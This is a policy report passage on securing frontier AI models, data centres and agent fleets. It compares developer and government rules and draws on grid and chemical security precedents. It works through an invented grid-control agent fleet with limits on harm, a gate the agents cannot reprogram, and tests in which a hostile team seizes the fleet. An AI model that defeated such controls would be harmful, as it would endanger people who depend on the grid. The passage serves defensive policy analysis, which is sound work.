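Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to compare with others because it uses RAND's scale of security levels. The company calls for the strictest security for models that can do AI research, which a thief could use to build better models. But it presents the levels as recommendations for the whole field and warns that one company's security does much less good if others don't match it.

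Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new version relies on published goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This may describe more honestly what a company under competitive pressure would do, but a rival's progress can now affect whether Anthropic pauses, even if Anthropic's own security hasn't changed.

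In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks under the company's policy. It had already paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet strengthened controls, and it began releasing Astra to selected customers two days after the announcement. The pause is evidence that the policy affects decisions, but OpenAI itself decides when a model reaches a level and when the safeguards are good enough.

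The three policies focus on theft and misuse of models. None states how long a building should hold out against armed intruders or what should happen after an air strike. A developer that rents machines may not control the building, so it has to write its promises into the lease.

### Tampering falls between the rules

The rules for developers deal mostly with theft, while those for data centres deal mostly with outages. The security commitment in the EU's code covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. NIS2 requires data centre companies to prepare for fires and power cuts, but they may know nothing about the training runs on their machines.

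Neither set of rules deals well with covert tampering. The code's specific measure against sabotage of training is to check the training data, which would not reveal that an insider had altered a checkpoint while a run was paused, as in the example at the start of this report. Restrictions on access would make the change harder, but the code doesn't require a company to compare each checkpoint with an independent record before restarting. California's law mentions unauthorised changes to weights but lets the company decide how to prevent them.

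Responsibility can also be unclear. NIST describes a "trust dilemma" among a data centre's operator, a model's owner and the customers who use the model, because each has to protect itself from the other two. If the operator's technician changes the model, both the operator and the owner may still have met their formal duties.

### Thresholds that ignore the fleet

The EU AI Act and the state laws in California and New York classify developers by the computation used to train their models, sometimes combined with revenue. The thresholds don't depend on how many agents a company runs or what permissions it gives them, so a developer faces the same threshold whether it runs 30 copies of a model or 30,000.

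The rules cover some of what an agent fleet could do. Signatories of the EU's code must assess the risk that people could lose the ability to direct or shut down a model, and large developers in California must assess catastrophic risks from using models internally. But these duties depend on the developer's own assessment, and they don't set a maximum time for stopping a fleet or require a drill. Site security rules don't fill this gap, because agents can attack outside targets even from a perfectly guarded data centre.

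A company that runs another developer's model may have none of the developer's duties. Even if it gives thousands of agents access to banks or power stations, the main rules on model security still apply to the developer. The operator's industry may have its own rules about computer systems, but few regulators wrote them with agent fleets in mind.

### Declarations and inspections

Most of these rules depend on what companies report about themselves. RAND notes that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches raise doubts about whether self-regulation is enough. It also notes that overly strict rules could burden small companies and slow innovation.

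Outside reviews are the usual compromise, but the EU's code requires regular independent security reviews only if a company judges its own expertise inadequate. NIST also points out that traditional audits capture a single moment, while the models and software in an AI data centre keep changing, so it recommends automatic logging instead. Logs can show who opened a door or copied a file, but they can't show whether guards would stop an armed group.

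National authorities in the EU can physically inspect the largest data centre operators under NIS2, but the biggest AI clusters are in the United States. The AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents from developers and test their models, but gives it no right to enter a data centre abroad. The Commission could fine a company for poor security at a site in Indiana, but it would have to rely on documents, interviews and the company's cooperation to learn about the site.

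## How should the level of security be set for a given deployment?

Most current rules require "adequate" or "appropriate" security, so someone still has to decide what is adequate for a particular deployment. That person needs a trigger, meaning a fact about a model, site or fleet that brings stricter requirements into force, and a way to turn the trigger into testable measures.

### Four possible triggers

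The most direct trigger for stronger security is what a model can do. Google DeepMind's policy uses this trigger, and it makes sense to protect a model that can find flaws in widely used software better than one that can't. But Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. Suppose a developer trains a model for four months and tests its hacking ability at the end. A thief who takes a checkpoint late in the fourth month gets nearly all of that ability from a site still classified as low-risk.

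Governments use the amount of computing power as a stand-in for how dangerous a model is. Developers know roughly how much a training run will need before it starts, and few companies can afford the largest runs. Belfield adds that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. But computing power can overstate or understate the danger. A huge weather model might exceed California's threshold and be no use to a hacker. And if better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and would be just as dangerous despite falling far below the threshold.

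Size is a better trigger when the harm depends on size. Large data centres can change their electricity demand almost instantly, which can destabilise the grid, and a larger site causes a larger swing. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the American transmission grid, issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), which requires standards for such "computational loads" by the end of the year. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* explains that data centres could come directly under grid rules for the first time. Megawatts are a sensible trigger for these rules, which protect the grid from the data centre, but they indicate little about how dangerous the models inside are.

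The number of agents can be a misleading guide to how much security a deployment needs. A fleet of 50,000 agents that summarise documents on a closed network can do less damage than one agent that can open circuit breakers. What the agents are permitted to do is a better guide, but it is harder to measure because permissions combine. If one agent can write maintenance programs and another can run them, together they can do things that neither could do alone.

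The harm possible in a deployment's intended use is a good basis for deciding how much protection it needs against outages, since losing a model matters more to a hospital than to an advertising agency. It is a poor basis for deciding how much protection it needs against theft, because a thief could use the advertising agency's model for hacking if the model is capable of it.

A regulator can use a different trigger for each kind of threat. Capability is a suitable trigger for protection against theft, with computing power as a provisional trigger until the tests are done. The harm possible in use is suitable for outages and tampering, and the agents' authority is suitable for seizure. One deployment could then need strict protection against seizure but only ordinary protection against theft. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues already allows something similar, since it would apply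 different parts of the intelligence agencies' building rules depending on whether an owner mainly fears the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also fears sabotage, misbehaving models and the theft of research methods.

### The American grid rule

In 2013 somebody disabled a substation in Metcalf, California, with rifle fire. Grid operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. Nobody has gone to prison for the attack, according to Huntress' *NERC CIP-014 Standard Explained*, an interview with a drafter of the rule that followed.

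FERC gave the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the non-profit that writes and enforces grid reliability rules, 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and NERC did so in 77. FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) approved the proposed standard, CIP-014, and companies had to start complying in October 2015. CIP-014 applies to owners of substations at 500 kilovolts or more, and of some substations between 200 and 499 kilovolts. The drafters wanted to cover only the most critical of about 55,000 substations.

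Owners first identify the substations that could make the grid unstable, split it apart or start a spreading failure if an attacker disabled them. An outside party checks the result. If another company operates a critical site, the owner has to notify it. The companies then assess each critical site's weaknesses and the threats to it, and write and carry out a security plan. An outside party reviews both the assessment and the plan.

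By February 2018, NERC had audited about 45% of the companies with critical sites and found no serious violations. It had identified 19 lesser problems, two of which warranted fines, and was still reviewing 11 of them. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* concluded that year that the grid was probably more secure than it had been five years earlier, but not necessarily as secure as the industry's own risk assessments required. Although the audits showed that companies were following the rule, they could not measure how many attacks it had prevented.

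Most criticism of CIP-014 concerns the substations it leaves out. In 2016, a rifle attack on a 69-kilovolt substation in Utah reportedly cut power to 13,000 customers for up to eight hours. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 42,000 customers without power in cold weather. The outage was serious for the county, but it was not the kind of spreading failure that CIP-014 is meant to prevent.

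FERC then asked NERC whether the rule should cover more substations, whether the risk assessments needed clearer criteria, and whether every site should have some minimum protection. NERC rejected wider coverage and a minimum for every site. But it found that companies were assessing risk inconsistently, sometimes without adequate technical studies, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), a note by Ontario's grid operator, IESO.

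In September 2026, FERC (2026) approved a new version, CIP-014-4, which takes effect in October 2028, almost six years after the Moore County attack. Owners will have to document their method, simulate how the grid behaves in the moments after an attack, and consider what happens if an attacker also hits a neighbouring site. *CIP-014-4 Approved*, by the industry consultant Ampyx Cyber, notes that smaller substations still have no minimum protection.

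A similar rule for AI would benefit from the outside check, which makes it harder for an owner to leave an inconvenient site off the list. It should also specify the assessment method from the start. That will be harder than it was for the grid, because engineers can simulate a substation failure but have no comparable model of which services would stop if an AI cluster failed.

### The American chemical programme

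The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, required companies to tell the Department of Homeland Security if they held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. The department, rather than the owners, decided which sites were high-risk and placed each of those in one of four tiers, with stricter standards for higher tiers. Owners could choose their own security measures, but inspectors checked them. Companies also had to vet prospective employees for links to terrorism, as Kinnard and Santana reported for the Associated Press.

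The department said that more than 3,000 sites had removed, reduced or changed their stocks of dangerous chemicals. If so, the programme had made many sites less dangerous without adding guards, although some of the chemicals may have moved elsewhere.

In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,100 waiting security plans. It also found that the tiers reflected possible deaths and injuries but not economic damage. That April, a fertiliser store in West, Texas, exploded after a fire and killed 15 people. The owner had never reported the store's ammonium nitrate to the programme, so the department had not assessed the site. An AI regulator could easily miss a small company whose agents control something dangerous, though it would have little trouble finding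 a gigawatt cluster.

Congress had extended CFATS four times with bipartisan support (HSToday, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*). In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but a senator blocked the bill and the programme's authority expired on 28 July (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). The government can no longer require sites to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans, according to a notice from CISA, the agency that ran the programme (*Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*). CISA still offers voluntary help.

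That notice was still in place in September 2025, and there is no public sign that Congress has revived the programme since. A month after the lapse, the agency's director told Bloomberg Law that the risk was growing every day (*Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap*, 2023). The trade news service 3E reports that industry associations have also been pushing to bring the programme back, which suggests that many of their members found the cost bearable. A government that sets tiers for AI sites should avoid giving the whole system an expiry date, or at least write the main duties into contracts that would outlast it.

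### A fleet that helps run a power grid

Companies that run the power grid are already starting to use AI tools. FERC's 2026 security audits raised the tools' access to protected systems as a concern, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. The deployment below goes further, and all its figures are invented.

A utility supplies two million people, who use 3,000 megawatts on average. It lets 200 agents schedule power stations and open and close breakers at 60 substations. The agents use a rented model in a data centre 500 km away, and human operators in a control room can override them. This fleet would fall below almost any threshold based on the number of agents or computing power, so strict requirements would apply only if they were based on the fleet's authority and the harm it could do.

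The utility faces four possible losses. A thief could take the model weights, or the agents' credentials and maps of the grid. Someone could tamper with the model, its instructions or the readings it receives, so that it makes bad decisions at a critical moment. If the agents went down, people would have to run the grid themselves. An attacker who seized the fleet could black out the whole area.

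States have a motive to attack a rival's grid, and reportedly Russian hackers did so in Ukraine in 2015. When the utility plans for tampering and seizure, it should therefore assume the attacker is a leading state hacking group with help from one insider. The cause of an outage hardly matters, so for outages it should assume that the data centre is completely unavailable.

| Loss | Attacker or cause | Target |
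| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft | Criminal hackers and one bribed employee | Stolen credentials stop working within an hour; the developer protects the weights according to the model's abilities |
| Tampering | State hacking group with one insider | Nobody can change the model, instructions or permissions alone, and no altered file reaches the live grid |
| Outage | Loss of the whole data centre | People take over within five minutes and can run the grid for 30 days |
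| Seizure | State hacking group in full control of the fleet | The fleet cuts off at most 100 MW before people regain control |

At 1.5 kilowatts per person, 100 MW supplies about 67,000 people. The utility can work out what it has to do to stay within that limit:

most power lost = (power the fleet may cut off per minute) × (minutes until people stop it)

If the agents can cut off at most 20 MW a minute and the operators can stop them within five minutes, the agents can cut off at most 100 MW. If the operators took 30 minutes, the agents could cut off up to 600 MW, a fifth of the area's demand.

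The most important measure is to put a simple controller between the agents and the breakers, one that the agents cannot reprogram. It must enforce the 20 MW limit and reject any switching that would leave the grid unable to survive the failure of one more line, because even a small change in the wrong place can overload other lines and start a spreading failure. Grids already have automatic relays that disconnect some customers within seconds if supply suddenly drops. The utility should keep those relays out of the agents' reach, so that the controller does not slow down a real emergency response.

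Tampering may look like routine maintenance. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier's update can change how an AI tool behaves without being detected by the utility's approval process. The supply contract should therefore let the utility keep its current version of the model until it has tested the next one on a simulated grid. Two people should approve every change, and the approval gate should use its own measurements in case somebody falsifies the agents' readings.

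The outage target depends more on people than on machines. Operators who only watch the agents will slowly lose the skill to run the grid without them, so each shift might work without agents one day a month. If the utility cut its control room staff to save money, it would miss the target, and the data centre would need hardening and a backup site.

Each target also needs a test. To test for seizure, a hostile team gets full control of a copy of the fleet and tries to black out a simulated grid. The design fails if the team ever cuts off more than 100 MW. To test for an outage, a manager switches the fleet off without warning at a busy hour and times how long it takes for its work to be taken over. To test for tampering, a tester alters a file and checks that the change never goes live. To test for theft, a tester tries to use a credential copied two hours earlier. The utility should repeat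 the relevant tests after any change to the model or its permissions, and outside reviewers should check the results, as they do under CIP-014.

The strictest requirements apply to the gate, the control room and the substations. The data centre could burn down without causing a blackout, so this use alone does not justify putting it under concrete. This saves a lot of money, because a control room costs far less to guard than a data centre.

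### Why expected-loss arithmetic is fragile

The utility could instead try to calculate how much security is worth buying. A two-day blackout of the whole area would cut off 3,000 megawatts × 48 hours = 144,000 megawatt-hours of supply. If each lost megawatt-hour did $10,000 of damage, the total would be $1.44 billion, before counting any deaths. Suppose the gate costs $2 million a year and would prevent every such blackout.

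| Chance of a blackout each year, without the gate | Expected loss per year | Worth $2 million a year? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | $14.4 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.44 million | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $144,000 | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | $14,400 | No |

The gate pays for itself if the annual chance of an attack is above about 1 in 720, but nobody has the data to tell whether it is. The utility can't learn much from its own experience, because even if the chance were 1 in 100, it would have a 90% probability of going ten years without an attack. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 1 in 720, it would need more than 2,000 years without an attack, during which neither the attackers nor the technology changed.

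Asking experts doesn't solve the problem either, because the decision can depend almost entirely on how much the utility trusts one of them. Suppose one expert puts the annual probability at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. If the utility weights them equally, the expected loss is $7.2 million a year and the gate is well worth its cost. If it gives the first expert a weight of only 10%, the expected loss is $1.45 million a year and the gate costs more than it saves.

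It is more reliable to set a limit on the harm, such as 100 MW, and use costs to find the cheapest way to meet it. The break-even figure is still useful as a check. Few people could confidently say that the chance of a successful attack is below 1 in 720 a year for a grid that hostile states have reason to target, so the gate looks worth buying. But somebody has to decide, on grounds other than engineering, that 67,000 people without power is tolerable and 600,000 is not, and the people who would lose power should have some say in that decision.

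### Fixed rules or performance targets

The grid example uses performance targets, which state a result and leave the method to the operator. A regulator could instead prescribe measures, such as two locks on every control room. NERC opposed a fixed minimum, arguing that it would ignore differences in threat and would not stop a sophisticated attack. It preferred to combine site-specific security with spare equipment and a fast response. Speakers at a conference held by FERC and NERC also opposed mandatory minimums, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-014*.

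NERC's argument shows that a minimum isn't enough for the most critical sites, but a minimum could still be useful at the others, where the alternative may be no requirement at all. CFATS let owners choose their own measures, so officials had to judge thousands of different plans, which helps explain the backlog. A regulator could avoid both problems by setting a short list of fixed rules for most AI operators and performance targets for the most dangerous, as the IAEA suggests for nuclear sites.

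### Who should describe the attacker?

Each performance target rests on a design basis threat, which the EU's code leaves the company to write. The company knows its systems best, but it can save money by assuming a weak attacker. Its interests can differ from the public's. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, which would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime.

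Governments know more about foreign spies than companies do and have less reason to play down the threat. They can also be slow, as the years spent on CIP-014-4 show, and a threat description that includes secret intelligence is hard to share with engineers who have no clearance. Nevo suggests speeding up clearances for key staff and having American intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems every three months. These hackers would be a much more realistic opponent than any that companies could hire, though some companies would hesitate to let them attack their networks.

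For high-consequence deployments, it seems better for the state to write the description of the threat, provided it consults the companies and revises the description often. The company can then choose its defences, and an outside body can check them. For ordinary uses, a company's own description is probably good enough.

### Invest early or wait?

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Buildings, chips and staff take years to prepare, so it wants companies to start preparing now, but not to switch to SL5 immediately. Nevo argues the same and adds that having the tools ready would not in itself slow AI development.

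An owner can test the argument with rough numbers. Suppose preparing a site for SL5 adds $1 billion to its cost, and rebuilding it later would cost $5 billion. Preparing early is cheaper if the chance of needing SL5 is above 20%. If rebuilding also closed a site like New Carlisle for six months, the idle equipment would add about $3.8 billion, and the threshold would fall to about 11%. Neither calculation includes the cost of a theft that happens before the rebuilding is finished.

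The case for waiting is that the SL5 draft still has open questions, including some about vetting and long-distance links, so a company that built to version 0.1 might have to rebuild for version 2. It would make sense to start with preparations that are useful under almost any final standard, such as leaving space for thicker walls and making requests to chip makers, and to postpone the more uncertain ones.

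IAPS proposes a security standard for AI data centres that would start with today's best practices and be strengthened in phases until it protects against attacks by states. Governments could require their suppliers to meet it or make it a condition for exporting chips, and companies could use it to reassure insurers and investors. IAPS also calls for public funding of research that companies neglect, such as how to protect chips from spies who measure their emissions, and for a gradual shift away from Chinese components.

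Phasing in security standards gives companies time, but it could lock in buildings with weak security. If the basic standard arrives in one year and the strict one five years later, most of the sites built in between will meet only the basic one. Regulators could avoid this by publishing a draft of the strict standard early, so that designers can leave room for it.

### Is it worth guarding weights that others will soon match?

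Developers of open models publish their weights for anyone to download. If their models trail the best closed ones by only six months, stealing a closed model gives a thief at most a six-month head start, and spending billions to prevent that may look excessive.

A six-month lead can still matter a great deal. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer can use that time to help others fix them before everyone has the same ability. The lead may also be larger than average in a particular dangerous skill, and developers of open models may withhold their most dangerous versions. A thief inside a laboratory might also copy research code or an unannounced model.

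The argument is much stronger for older models. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, strict protection of the weights achieves little, and the company could move its guards and custodians to the next model. The other losses are still possible, however. If the utility in the example ran its agents on a model that anyone can download, it would no longer need to protect the weights from theft, but it would still need to protect every other target.

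### Secrecy, cost and the advantage of size

Publishing a security plan may help an attacker, but the public has trouble trusting a plan it can't see. When FERC ordered the grid standard, it told NERC to keep sensitive details confidential while letting regulators inspect whatever they needed. The detailed audit findings are therefore secret, and outsiders mostly have to rely on NERC's statement that the results are encouraging. Regulators could publish more without naming any site, such as how many sites they tested, how many failed and how long the repairs took.

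AI companies can be too secretive even with the government. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not report a significant breach to the authorities in 2023 because it believed the attacker had no links to a foreign state. A company is poorly equipped to judge that alone. IAPS recommends that companies report breaches and near misses to the government, which could share declassified warnings in return.

Belfield argues that rules for frontier developers would cost them little compared with the cost of training, and would affect only a few rich companies. The relative cost rises as requirements get stricter, and it is higher for smaller sites. A $200 million security programme adds 0.5% to the cost of a $40 billion site but 20% to that of a $1 billion one. Belfield also suggests that governments could let companies buy large numbers of advanced chips only if they follow the rules. This would be a powerful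 incentive, but it would also let officials decide who may compete, and the largest companies would have the most lobbyists to influence those decisions.

Small companies should meet the same security targets as large ones when their models could do as much harm if stolen. Governments could lower the cost by building the secure sites that Nevo proposes and renting space in them on equal terms, so that a small company could meet a strict standard without building its own site. The owner of such a site would still have to decide who gets space when there isn't enough for everyone.
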